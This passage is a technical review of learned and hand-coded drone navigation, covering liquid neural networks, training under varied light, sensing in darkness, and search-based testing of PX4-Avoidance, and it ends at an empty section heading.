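The time constant is the time the neuron takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its resting value. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 seconds. If the input makes $f$ zero, the state decays towards zero with a time constant of 10 seconds. If the input raises $f$ to 0.9, the state moves towards $0.9A$ with a time constant of 1 second. The input therefore affects both the value the state approaches and how quickly it approaches it.

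*Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, MIT EECS's announcement of the study, states that a liquid network's parameters can change over time. In these flights, however, the weights stayed fixed after training, and only the neurons' states and speed of response changed.

Because $f$ depends on $x$, a computer has to solve the equation in many small steps. The closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC, replaces the solver with a formula that approximates the solution:

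$$x(t) = \sigma(-f\,t)\,g + \left[1 - \sigma(-f\,t)\right]h$$

Here $f$, $g$ and $h$ are the outputs of three small networks that receive the state and the input, $t$ is the elapsed time, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At $t = 0$, $g$ and $h$ have equal weight. $f$ again controls the speed of change. If it is 2 per second, the weight of $g$ falls to 45% after 0.1 seconds and 12% after 1 second.

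The MIT team flew both versions and calls the one that solves the differential equation a neural circuit policy, or NCP. Both have four sparsely connected layers modelled on the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*.

### Learning to fly to a chair

A human pilot flew the drone between five targets in a wood, and the team split the recordings into separate approaches to a target. The team trained each network on all five targets, then trained it further on the one used in the tests, a red camping chair.

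The team also simulated approaches to a target by repeatedly cropping a single photograph, moving the window towards the target and shrinking it so that the target appeared to drift to the centre and grow. A simple rule supplied the correct commands. The turning command, for example, was 0.01 times the target's horizontal distance from the image centre in pixels. These sequences enlarged the training set more than 2.5-fold. The team also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added noise.

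Every network had the same type of convolutional front end, which condensed each image to 128 numbers. The part under test turned those numbers into velocity commands, which the drone's commercial flight controller carried out. Besides the two liquid networks and the LSTM, the team tested a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which detects patterns across a series of images, and two continuous-time networks that are not liquid, ODE-RNN and GRU-ODE.

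### Results in new places and at longer distances

Each flight began about 10 metres from the chair, with the chair in view, and counted as a success if the drone came within 2 metres and kept the chair centred for 10 seconds. The first four columns give successes out of 40. The last two give successes out of 10, from a test in the training woods with the drone starting further away.

| Network | Training woods | Another spot in the woods | Lawn | Patio | 20 m | 30 m |
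|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 2 |
| NCP (liquid) | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| TCN | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the chair to another part of the woods caused little trouble, and three of the networks did better there than at the original spot. The lawn and patio were much harder. The lawn had buildings, windows and reflective metal in view, and the patio had other chairs as decoys, some of them red.

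The results are evidence about new places more than about new seasons. Daniela Rus, who led the research, said in the announcement that the drone could learn to find an object in a summer forest and then do so in winter. But the training images shown in the paper come from summer, autumn and winter, and none of its success rates isolates the effect of a change of season.

### A rotated chair, a moving chair and altered images

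On the lawn, the team turned the chair by 90 and 180 degrees, then hid part of it behind a black curtain. The LSTM's success rate halved at both angles and fell by 60% with the curtain. The CfC's success rate stayed above 80% at both angles but dropped to about 60% with the curtain. The NCP's success rate did not fall with the curtain, but it fell by around 40% when the chair was turned by 90 degrees.

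In a longer test, the drone had to visit three chairs in turn among decoys. The CfC completed 14 of 20 runs and the LSTM 6 of 20. A hand-coded rule determined when the drone had reached a chair, using a map of the image regions the network responded to most strongly. A network with a blurred map could therefore fail this test even if it steered well. The CfC also flew four laps of a triangle of chairs, reaching 12 chairs in a row.

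When people moved the chair around a figure of eight on the lawn, the CfC followed it for an average of 8.8 stages and the LSTM for 5.8. On a windy sports field with strong glare, the liquid networks followed the chair only slightly further than the LSTM did, but the CfC detected it at the start more than twice as often as the LSTM.

Finally, the team changed the brightness, contrast, saturation or noise of recorded images, without flying. It fed the original and altered sequences to each network and added up the commanded velocities to find how far apart the two flights would have ended. The CfC's path moved least under all four changes. However, training had included all four kinds of change, and the simulated drone's view did not change when its path did. The LSTM was among the steadiest networks here too but reached the chair in only 11 of 40 patio flights, so steady output on altered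 images was a poor guide to flight in a new place.

### The causal explanation

Chahine and colleagues attribute the liquid networks' success to their ability to learn what caused the pilot's actions. The pilot turned because of where the chair was, but in the recordings those turns also coincided with particular trees and patches of light. A network that relies on the trees copies the pilot well in the woods but fails on the lawn.

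Their theoretical support is an earlier proof that the liquid differential equation has the form of a dynamic causal model, provided $f$ meets certain mathematical conditions. Such a model can represent how an outside intervention changes a system. But a network with this form can still learn the wrong cause, as the flights suggest. The NCP uses the liquid equation, and on the lawn it succeeded in 23 flights, while the LSTM succeeded in 25.

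The attention maps are more direct evidence. To make one, a program averages the activity in each convolutional layer. It enlarges the last layer's average to the size of the layer before, multiplies the two averages, and repeats this back to the input image. All the layers responded strongly to the areas that appear bright. The chair stood out from the start of the flight in the liquid networks' maps, while the other networks' maps were less focused on it.

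These maps describe only the front end, not how the rest of the network uses its output. In two of the published examples, the LSTM's front end detected the chair but the drone flew elsewhere. The patio flights are better evidence that the CfC relied on the chair, because the researchers changed the background and added decoys.

Differences in memory may also help explain the robustness. Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, trained recurrent networks to copy an expert at simulated games and then changed the games' conditions. CfCs did best after the change, particularly when the researchers restricted the connections between neurons to a simpler, "low-rank" pattern. The measurements suggest that CfCs have shorter memories than LSTMs, which may stop them from learning accidental patterns in long sequences.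 If so, some of the robustness comes from short memory and simple connections, which other networks could also have.

### Is the robustness exclusive to liquid networks?

The flights were numerous enough to show that the CfC outperformed the LSTM on the lawn and the patio. If the two networks were equally good, a gap as wide as the one on the lawn would occur by chance about one time in 100, and a gap as wide as the one on the patio less than one time in 1,000. But the 80 flights covered only these two clearly new places.

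Two of the rival networks also failed often in the woods where they had trained. The TCN reached the chair there in 3 of 40 flights and GRU-ODE in 20, so their failures elsewhere are weak evidence about robustness. That leaves the LSTM and ODE-RNN as useful comparisons. The team tuned every network with the same automated search, which is fair, but the search scored them on how accurately they copied recorded commands, not on success in flight.

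The task was simple as well. The chair was large and in view at the start, and the drone did not have to plan a route. Ramin Hasani, one of the researchers, described the tests in the announcement as "controlled and straightforward scenarios". An outside expert, Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, called the performance remarkable but said his optimism depended on other experiments confirming the results. Kao (2022), in *Robust Flight Navigation with Liquid Neural Networks*, had already claimed that this robustness was exclusive to liquid networks, but that thesis is an earlier version of the same work.

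### Training in a reconstructed room

Some of the same researchers repeated the comparison with training entirely in simulation. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) took 430 photographs of an indoor flight room with a phone and reconstructed the room using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. The reconstruction keeps the lighting of the original photographs, a limit that later work addresses by making the light adjustable.

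The drone had to fly to a target, stop, and turn left if the target was red or right if it was blue. A hand-coded controller that received the target's true position flew the training flights. The main liquid network, a CfC, trained on images taken at irregular intervals, while a second CfC and the LSTM trained on images taken at a steady three per second. The simulation results below come from 100 flights, and the real-world results come from 40 flights in each place.

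| Network | Reconstructed room | Real room | Campus lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, irregular intervals | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| CfC, three images per second | 79% | 55% | Not flown |
| LSTM, three images per second | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

The second and third rows are the fairer comparison, and the CfC's advantage in the real room is still large. But the LSTM's recurrent part had about 25 times as many adjustable weights, so the networks differed in size as well as type.

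The realism of the training images mattered at least as much. When the team trained the networks on plain simulator images and tested them in the reconstructed room, the main CfC, a liquid network, succeeded in 3% of flights and the LSTM in 6%.

Some of the differences between networks in the 2023 flights may also reflect which copy the team happened to fly, because it tested only one final version of each network. In a test reported in the appendix, Quach and colleagues trained five copies of the main CfC on the plain simulator's images and sent each through a series of up to 100 targets in the same simulator. The copies reached 94.4, 94.2, 7.2, 5.1 and 4.5 targets on average. Five LSTMs that also received the elapsed time averaged between 0.6 and 9.9, so three of the five CfC copies did worse than the best LSTM.

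### Other teams and pretrained vision

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2023 flights. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), which compares liquid and ordinary recurrent networks, still calls for stress tests in rapidly changing environments.

*LNN-Fly* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up from a separate group, used LiDAR and varied the timing of data and control steps instead of the scenery. In simulation, a standard CfC, an LSTM and the paper's own liquid network all completed 20 of 20 flights with fresh data 30 times a second. When the LiDAR data refreshed every fifth step, the standard CfC completed 17 flights, the paper's network 18 and the LSTM 11. At five control steps a second, the LSTM completed none and the paper's network completed 12, but a version of that network that assumed the usual interval between steps completed 5.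 These results support using elapsed time in liquid networks, but they do not test whether such networks ignore the background.

Another way to cope with new scenery is to take a large vision model already trained on a huge collection of images, leave its weights unchanged, and train a small network to fly using its output. Chahine, Quach and colleagues (2024) did this in *Flex* with a model trained on both images and text. Their policy learned from 300 simulated flights to a red or blue ball, then followed written instructions to fly to new objects.

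The controller had no liquid layer and no memory. In a simulated stadium that looked nothing like the training scene, it succeeded in at least about 90% of flights on most tests. A simpler network using the same vision model failed almost completely there, so the pretrained model was not enough by itself. The team reports "no notable failures" on a real campus lawn but doesn't give the number of flights. The vision model was too slow for the drone's computer, so a machine on the ground had to run it, about once a second.

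Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026), in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, report clearer counts. Their drone receives a photograph and must fly to the spot where it was taken. A frozen vision model feeds an LSTM, and the policy outputs thrust and rotation rates with no separate estimate of position or speed. After training in 800 scanned buildings, it succeeded in 82.3% of 1,000 simulated flights in 100 new ones. On a real drone in an unfamiliar indoor arena, it succeeded in 21 of 25 flights (exact 95% confidence interval 64% to 95%).

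This is a different task from flying to a chair, so the percentages are not comparable. Still, the system that worked in many unfamiliar buildings included an LSTM, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only liquid networks are robust. Variety in training probably helped too. *Skytopia* (2026) describes another policy trained in many reconstructed scenes and flown without further training at three sites: one indoors, one in the open and one in woodland. It succeeded in 56.7% of flights to a photographed goal, with 20 flights at each site, so new scenery remains difficult even after varied training.

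### The missing hand-coded tracker

Neither the 2023 study nor the one by Quach and colleagues flew a hand-coded tracker that had to find the target in camera images, although most of such a tracker already existed. The rule used to label the artificial approaches turns the chair's position in the image into commands, so the only missing part was a program to find the chair, perhaps by colour and shape.

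A fair test would tune that tracking program only on images from the training woods, then fly it from the same starting positions as the networks. The tracker would first have to succeed reliably in the woods to show that it was a competent baseline. The learned policy could be called more robust only if the tracker then lost more of its performance on the lawn and patio. If each flew 40 times on the patio, the CfC's 27 completed flights would be significantly better at the usual 5% level only if the tracker completed 17 or fewer.

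Nascivera and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in simulation. Their hand-coded controller used visual servoing, which matches points in the current image to points in the goal image and moves the camera to bring them together. It found the matches with SIFT, a standard hand-designed method, and received exact depth and the drone's exact state. A second version received perfect matches instead. The table gives success rates over 1,000 flights in each of two sets of new buildings, using the speed setting at which the servoing succeeded most often.

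| System | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Visual servoing with SIFT | 40.8% | 80.1% |
| Visual servoing with perfect matches | 74.6% | 95.7% |

In most of the SIFT version's failures in the first set, the drone hovered almost motionless, typically about 5 metres from its goal, apparently because the matches were unreliable. In the second set, the same control method beat the learned policy when given perfect matches, and nearly all its remaining failures were collisions. The learned policy's advantage over the SIFT version therefore came largely from recognising the scene better. Combining pretrained vision with hand-coded servoing might close much of the gap, but the comparison did not test this.

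## Changes of light

How much a change of light affects a drone depends largely on its sensors and how it estimates its position. Learned and hand-coded controllers can both fail when a camera image is too dark or blurred to use.

*Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Lv, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a learned policy. The drone steered through forest at 10 m/s using a colour camera, and did much better at twilight if its simulated training had included changes of light. The best measurements of hand-coded flight come from a dim room where a camera-based state estimator failed. None of these teams flew a learned and a hand-coded navigation system over the same course as the light changed, so the evidence does not show which performs better under those conditions.

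### From light to measurements

A camera collects light for a short exposure time. In dim surroundings it must collect light for longer or amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. A longer exposure blurs the image if the drone is moving. When the camera turns at $\omega$ radians per second, the blur in pixels is roughly

$$b = f\,\omega\,t_e$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $t_e$ is the exposure time. For a camera 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, $f$ is 320. If the drone turns at 2 radians per second, an exposure of 2 milliseconds smears each point over about 1.3 pixels, and one of 12 milliseconds smears it over about 7.7.

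In strong sunlight, a camera may record lit ground as white and the shade beside it as black, because it can capture only a limited range of brightness. Glare can hide an obstacle, and the sharp edge of a shadow can look like one. These effects disturb both networks that steer from colour images and hand-coded software that tracks visual features to estimate the drone's position.

Many depth cameras project an infrared pattern, so they can measure distance without visible light. Lv and colleagues note that sunlight can interfere with these cameras outdoors. LiDAR is almost unaffected, and SUPER, which uses a hand-coded planner, flew with it in complete darkness.

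Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal when the logarithm of its brightness changes by more than a set amount. The camera therefore works across a wide range of light levels and doesn't need long exposures, but it still needs some light.

### A hand-coded estimator in a dim room

*Autonomous Quadrotor Flight despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors* (2021) measured how a hand-coded state estimator responds to dimming light. The researchers switched off one of the drone's four rotors in flight, which left the drone spinning at more than 20 radians per second, and had it hover at a fixed point. The estimator combined data from motion sensors and a range sensor with visual features from a downward-facing camera. These features came from either ordinary images or images built from an event camera's signals.

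| Room brightness | Exposure of ordinary camera | Position error, ordinary camera | Position error, event camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lux (bright office) | 2 ms | 0.50 m | 0.48 m |
| 100 lux | 8 ms | 0.93 m | 0.42 m |
| 50 lux | 12 ms | Crash | 0.58 m |
| 10 lux | 12 ms | Crash | 0.89 m |
| 1 lux | 12 ms | Crash | Crash |

During a 12-millisecond exposure, the drone turned by about 14 degrees. At 50 lux the software still detected more than 20 features in a blurred image, but it could follow few of them from one image to the next. With a different camera, the same estimation method and flight controller worked in a tenth of the light.

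The exact limits apply only to this unusual drone. An intact quadrotor normally rotates much more slowly, so it should tolerate longer exposures. LiDAR would solve the problem of darkness, but fast rotation skews its point clouds, as *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports.

A learned policy that relies on a camera-based estimator has the same weakness. Swift's racing policy received an estimated state and no images, but Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, acknowledge that its perception system assumes the track will look as it did in training and can fail if it does not. They say human pilots handle such changes better, including changes in illumination. They suggest training the gate detector, and the model of errors in the position estimate, under more varied conditions. The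 MonoRace team varied the colours in its detector's training images but did not measure how much this helped in changed light.

### Building a forest with adjustable light

Lv and colleagues applied the same remedy to a policy that steers directly from colour images. They scanned ten forest scenes, each about 60 metres square, with handheld fisheye cameras, a LiDAR and a precise satellite positioning system. They then reconstructed them using Gaussian splatting, as Quach and colleagues had done with their indoor flight room.

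In the standard form of this technique, the coloured blobs that make up the scene keep their original lighting, so a trunk photographed in shadow stays dark whatever weather the simulation is supposed to show. Lv and colleagues instead compute the colour of each blob $i$ from separate parts:

$$c_i = \rho_i \odot \sum_m L^m\,O_i^m\,d_i^m$$

The term $\rho_i$ is the material's own colour, and $L$ describes the light arriving from every direction, which is the same for the whole scene. $O_i$ describes how much of that light nearby objects block, and $d_i$ covers local effects such as the direction the surface faces. The index $m$ runs over a standard set of patterns that together describe how light varies with direction. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the red, green and blue values separately.

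To find $O_i$, the program divides the scene into a grid. From each grid point, it measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction and marks the direction as blocked if that distance is below a threshold. For each blob, it then takes a weighted average of the results at the eight nearest grid points.

Separating material from light is difficult because a dark patch in a photograph could be dark bark in full light or pale bark in shadow. The team therefore estimated the light first. A neural network restored the brightness range the camera had lost in the brightest areas, and the program kept the resulting values of $L$ fixed while it estimated the materials.

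Once the scene is complete, changing $L$ changes the light but leaves the trees and their bark the same. At the start of each simulated flight, the program rotated the light around the vertical axis, changed its strength and tinted it. This form of domain randomisation can change the pattern of shadows as a moving sun would. The brightness changes in the liquid-network study could not, because they were applied to whole images.

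The policy receives the colour image along with the drone's heading, velocity and position relative to the goal. It outputs only how fast to turn. A formula sets the forward speed, slowing the drone in sharp turns, and a conventional controller holds the height. The team trained the policy in the original light until it succeeded in about 90% of simulated flights, then introduced the changes of light, control delays, errors in the estimated state and small shifts in the camera's position. The success rate dipped, then rose above 90%.

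### Sunshine, cloud and twilight

On the real drone, the team compared this policy with one trained only in the original light. Each flew ten times in each condition at a target speed of 10 m/s, with no further training.

| Light in training | Sunshine | Overcast | Twilight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Varied | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 26 of 30 |

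The policy trained in the original light did well under cloud, where shadows are soft, so its failures at twilight were probably due more to the light than to the trees. If varied training had made no difference, a gap as wide as the one at twilight would still appear about one time in 14, and a gap as wide as the one in the totals about one time in 25. The results are reasonable evidence that varied training helped, but there are too few of them to show by how much.

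Some of the gain may also have come from the other random changes made in the second stage of training. Lv and colleagues do not say whether the comparison policy was trained with those changes, and they do not give light levels in lux. They also do not say whether the test forests were among the ten they had scanned, so the flights test new light more clearly than new layouts.

The drone had a colour camera but no depth camera or LiDAR. A satellite receiver and an inertial sensor supplied its position and velocity, so twilight could not disturb these estimates. The experiment is therefore a good test of how the network responds to changed images, but it does not show how the system would perform if a camera also had to supply the drone's position, as it would where satellite signals are poor.

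Lv and colleagues claim to outperform existing methods significantly, based on a table of results from 11 earlier systems. Those systems used different sensors in different places, and the team did not fly them in its own forests. The table also lists a higher success rate for one of them, the differentiable-physics policy, which uses a depth camera: 90% at 7 to 23 m/s, compared with 80% at 10 m/s for the new policy. The table better supports the claim that the new policy flew much faster than the earlier colour-camera systems listed, none of which exceeded 2 m/s. The comparison includes no conventional hand-coded planner flown in the same three kinds of light.

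### Earlier tests with fewer lamps

Several years earlier, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues had varied the light in training in *Deep Drone Racing* (2019). In their hybrid system, a network chose a direction and speed from a colour image, and hand-coded software planned and flew a short trajectory. They trained the network in a plain simulator with random lighting, backgrounds and gate shapes. They trained a second network on real images of the test track, recorded in two lighting conditions.

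Both versions then flew a real drone around the four-gate track with four, two or one of the lights switched on. The researchers repeated each test ten times and measured how much of a five-lap run the drone completed. With four or two lights, the conditions in which the real images had been recorded, the two versions performed about equally well. With one light, the version trained in simulation did better. The paper reports an improvement of up to 36% in these real-world tests.

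The team also measured the network's errors on about 10,000 real images. Of the factors it compared, random lighting in training reduced the error most, and random gate shapes reduced it least. The team left backgrounds out of this comparison because earlier work had shown that varying them was essential.

Loquercio and colleagues also flew hand-coded alternatives, but not in the lighting test. When the drone had to pass through a narrow gap from starting angles of up to 30 degrees, a hand-coded detector succeeded in 70% of flights and the network in all of them. On the race track, the network also beat a system that used visual-inertial odometry to follow a planned path. These results show weaknesses in the hand-coded perception, but they do not show how it responds to a change of light.

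*SOUS VIDE* (2024) describes a colour-camera policy trained in a reconstruction of a single indoor scene. The team varied the drone's physics and starting state during training, but not the lighting. In normal light, the real drone completed all five flights through a gate and under a ladder. With the room at 40% of its original brightness, it completed four, and in the fifth it reached the end but faced the wrong way. Its average distance from the intended path grew from 17 to 24 centimetres. In even dimmer light, it consistently drifted off course from the start.

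The researchers found that the policy had trouble distinguishing dark objects from the dim background. The drone also estimated its velocity with a downward-facing optical-flow sensor, which measures how the image of the ground moves. Such sensors need light too, so a poorer velocity estimate may have contributed to the drift.

### Depth sensing at night

A policy that steers by depth images can avoid much of this problem. Lee and colleagues flew theirs at night in an outdoor arena lit by LEDs. It received depth images from an Intel RealSense D456 camera, the drone's velocity and orientation, and the direction and distance to the goal. The D456 can project its own infrared pattern, so the depth images did not have to depend on the LEDs. However, the state estimator used motion sensors and a separate greyscale camera, which needed visible light.

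None of the team's 20 outdoor flights ended in a crash, but the list of flights does not show which were at night, so the night and daytime success rates cannot be compared. The night flights show that the whole system can work under artificial light, but not that it can fly in darkness.

Singh, Khobragade and Sanket (2026), in *AsterNav*, tested much darker conditions. Their drone projects infrared dots and photographs them through a patterned mask in the lens. A dot's blur depends on its distance $Z$ from the camera:

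$$s = \frac{f^2\,|Z - Z_f|}{N\,(Z_f - f)\,Z}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in metres, $Z_f$ is the distance at which the lens is focused and $N$ describes the size of the aperture. When the lens is focused at half a metre, the blur grows by 50% between 1 and 2 metres but by only 11% between 2 and 3 metres, so the method works only up to about 2 metres. A network trained on artificial images converts the blurred dots into a depth map. A simple hand-coded planner then steers the drone straight ahead and moves it aside for anything close.

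The drone succeeded in 28 of 30 indoor flights at less than 0.001 lux, about as bright as starlight on a moonless night. It also succeeded in all 15 flights in one forest at up to 0.1 lux. These 43 successes in 45 flights give an exact 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99.5% for the success rate. The obstacles included matt black boxes and a rope 6 millimetres thick. In a second, sparser forest, the drone completed five more flights, reaching 3.5 m/s.

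Singh and colleagues attribute the failures in one passage to poorly tuned planner settings and in another to the autopilot's position-holding mode, which lacked reliable position estimates and struggled in strong wind. The drone carried a small downward light for its optical-flow sensor, but they describe this part of the system as far from reliable. It often prevented the drone from starting or made it drift. In near-total darkness, the drone detected obstacles more reliably than it held its position.

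Without a light source, even very sensitive cameras are of little use. In *NightSight*, Singh, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026) found that a large consumer camera barely showed a scene at 0.001 lux, even with a one-second exposure, which is far too long for a moving drone. An event camera did not show the scene either until the team switched on an infrared projector. With the projector, their network estimated distances of up to 2.5 metres with an average error of 7 centimetres. They report one flight test in the dark.

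*Monocular Event-Based Vision for Obstacle Avoidance with a Quadrotor* (2024) also reports indoor flights in the dark by a learned policy using an event camera. Motion capture supplied the drone's position, so the drone did not have to estimate it, the task that had given AsterNav the most trouble. The paper gives no separate success rate for the dark flights. In its recordings, switching the room lights on or off triggers a burst of signals unrelated to any obstacle, which is another drawback of event cameras.

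### Hand-coded and learned vision in the same darkness

The closest thing to a direct comparison was a bench test of AsterNav, in which Singh and colleagues compared their depth network with two hand-coded methods for interpreting the infrared dots. One looked for dots of a particular size, and the other matched each dot to a stored set of blur patterns. The researchers describe the simple approach as about half as good as the network, although it needed only about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The test favoured the hand-coded methods in one respect, because they only had to separate near from far, and the researchers then filled in the known distances. They did not report flights with either hand-coded method.

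Learning alone did not make vision work in the dark. Singh and colleagues also tested two general-purpose depth networks, DepthPro and MiDaS, on images from ordinary cameras, and both did badly at night without a torch. AsterNav's network had the advantage of infrared dots and of training on the blur they produce.

The AI Grand Prix will not settle how complete systems compare in changing light. According to its website, the physical qualifier was to take place indoors with consistent lighting, for fairness. The final is also indoors, and although the organisers warn that spectators' camera flashes may disturb the drones, they do not plan to vary the lighting as a test.

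## Searching for failures before flight and detecting unfamiliar input during it

The experiments described so far tested drones in conditions that researchers chose or that a program drew at random, and both kinds of test can miss rare failures. If a drone crashes on one layout in 1,000, a test of 300 random layouts has a 74% chance of including none that make it crash. Researchers can be more likely to find these failures if they have a program search for layouts that cause crashes. Another program can monitor the drone in flight and raise an alarm when something looks unusual.

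Searches have exposed many weaknesses in PX4-Avoidance, a widely used hand-coded obstacle avoider. No published study appears to have run the same search on both a learned policy and a hand-coded planner, so it is unclear which kind has more hidden failures.

### Random maps in AvoidBench

Yu, De Croon and De Wagter (2023), in *AvoidBench*, compared both kinds of planner on random maps. Their program scatters trees and bushes, or cylinders indoors, while keeping a minimum distance between them. It then computes two measures of difficulty. For traversability, it places an imaginary drone at many points, faces it in many directions and measures the distance $s_i$ it could fly straight ahead before hitting something:

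$$T = \frac{1}{N\,d_{drone}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

If a drone half a metre across can fly 10 metres on average, $T$ is 20. Higher values mean easier maps. The second measure, relative gap size, is the minimum spacing between obstacles minus their average width, divided by the drone's diameter. With a minimum spacing of 3 metres and obstacles 1 metre wide, the relative gap size for the same drone is 4.

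The team flew three planners on 30 simulated outdoor maps. EGO-Planner and MBPlanner, which chooses among short manoeuvres, were hand-coded. Agile was the learned policy from Loquercio's team, retrained on AvoidBench's scenes. All three succeeded more often on maps with higher traversability. The hand-coded planners had similar success rates, and both did better than Agile. But Agile flew faster, so the result fits the pattern in other benchmarks, where hand-coded planners did well at low speed.

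In 20 real trials on each of three maps, success rates were lower than on simulated maps of similar traversability. The flights also differed in length, which matters because a drone with a 90% chance of flying 20 metres safely has only an 81% chance of flying 40. After the team corrected for distance, the simulated and real results were close on all but the easiest map.

Traversability is an average over the whole map, so a map can score as easy and still contain a trap.

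### How a search closes in on a crash

Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023), in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe a search program now called Surrealist. It gives each layout a score, and a lower score means more danger:

$$F = \min_{p}\sum_{o} d(p,o) + 2\,\min_{p,\,o} d(p,o)$$

Here $p$ is a point on the flight path, $o$ is an obstacle and $d$ is the distance between them. The first term is lowest when the obstacles are close together and the drone flies near all of them. The second term is twice the drone's smallest distance from any obstacle.

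Suppose a drone flies through a 12-metre gap between two boxes, each 8 metres wide, and passes 3.5 metres from the nearer one. The first term is then the width of the gap, so the score is 12 + 2 × 3.5 = 19. The program moves one box 4 metres each way, simulates both layouts and keeps the one with the lower score. If neither improves on the current layout, it halves the step. The search might continue like this:

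| Step | Gap tried | What the drone does | Closest approach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 16 m | Flies through the gap | 3.5 m | 23 |
| 4 m | 8 m | Flies through the gap | 3.0 m | 14 |
| 4 m | 4 m | Flies through the gap | 1.2 m | 6.4 |
| 4 m | 0 m | Goes round both boxes | 3.5 m | 22 |
| 2 m | 6 m | Flies through the gap | 2.2 m | 10.4 |
| 2 m | 2 m | Goes round both boxes | 3.5 m | 24 |
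| 1 m | 5 m | Flies through the gap | 1.7 m | 8.4 |
| 1 m | 3 m | Hits a box | 0 m | 3 |

The program finds a crash after nine simulated layouts, including the first. Just closing the gap would have missed the crash, because the drone goes safely round when the gap is very narrow. If the drone crashes only in gaps between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, a random gap between 0 and 16 metres will fall in that range one time in 16. If the crash also requires an equally narrow range of box angles, random layouts will produce it one time in 256.

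A search can also settle on a layout that is more dangerous than similar ones and miss an even more dangerous layout, so finding no failures does not prove that a drone is safe.

Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella tested their search on PX4-Avoidance, an add-on to the open-source PX4 autopilot. The add-on uses a forward-facing camera to check the planned route and replaces waypoints that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. In testing, one box stood on the direct route, and the search could move a second box that started 15 metres to the side.

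The team ran the search ten times, and each run found a layout that caused crashes. Finding one took 37 layouts on average, or about four hours of simulation. On the most dangerous layouts, the drone crashed in about a quarter of flights and came within 1.5 metres of a box in 84%. As in the example, the drone flew safely around the boxes when they stood even closer together.

The method can also start from a recorded real flight. The flight log records the drone's path but may not include the obstacle's size or position, so the program first searches for a simulated box that makes the drone follow the same path. For a real flight past a cargo container in a car park, this search reduced the largest distance between the simulated and real paths from 6.9 to 1.1 metres with one starting guess, and from 2.3 to 1.1 metres with another. However, the search for crashes started from a different,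 simulated flight, and all the crashes happened in simulation.

### A competition to defeat PX4-Avoidance

The workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) has held a competition for such search programs since 2024. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Each program could place up to four boxes in a fixed area and had to leave the drone a feasible route. It could simulate up to 200 layouts for each of six missions, then submitted those it had found dangerous.

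The organisers simulated up to 20 of these layouts per mission, five times each. A flight earned 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 metres of a box, 2 points if it came within 1 metre and 1 point if it came within 1.5 metres. The score for a layout was

$$\frac{10\,P}{n^2\,t}$$

where $P$ is the average number of points, $n$ is the number of boxes and $t$ is the flight time in minutes. A two-box layout therefore scores four times as much as a four-box layout with the same points and flight time. The organisers also penalised programs for submitting layouts that led to nearly identical flights.

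Six entrants and the baseline, Surrealist, submitted 1,927 layouts in total. A program called WOGAN-UAV won. Many of the submitted layouts were not reliably dangerous. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) recalculated the results for three of the missions and counted only 117 of the 287 layouts sampled from the six entrants that brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box on average. One reason is that the simulated drone can take a different path each time it flies the same layout.

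The latest edition, in 2026, took place at both SBFT and ICST, a larger software-testing conference. ICST's *UAV Testing Competition* reports that the two venues ranked entrants separately. Programs could now simulate only 100 layouts per mission and chose which 20 to submit for scoring. Severity counted for half of the ranking, the variety of the layouts for a quarter, and the variety of the flight paths for a quarter.

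For three of the 2026 programs, including Surrealist, the counts from Shrinah and colleagues add up to 85 dangerous layouts out of 169 evaluated. Surrealist produced 79 layouts for one mission, but none of the 20 evaluated was dangerous on average.

Shrinah and colleagues also built their own search program. It uses a small neural network to predict the drone's closest approach from the size, position and angle of two boxes, so it can screen many layouts without simulating them. Of the 900 layouts it then simulated, 375 (42%) were dangerous, compared with 265 of 2,716 random layouts (10%). However, the team used those 2,716 simulations to develop the network, and the 42% does not count them. The random layouts were also for a different, simpler mission.

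A large number of failures may all come from the same weakness. Repeat simulations confirmed failures in 58 of the 60 layouts that the team's program chose under the 2025 and 2026 rules, but the flight paths were among the least varied. TLQD, a 2026 entrant, had only 21 confirmed layouts, though its flight paths were far more varied than any other program's.

These counts can't be compared with the crash rates in other drone experiments, because a layout can count as dangerous without causing a crash. For example, a learned policy's 2021 flight through a 0.8-metre gap in a hangar wall would have counted toward a search program's score.

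### Hesitation between two obstacles

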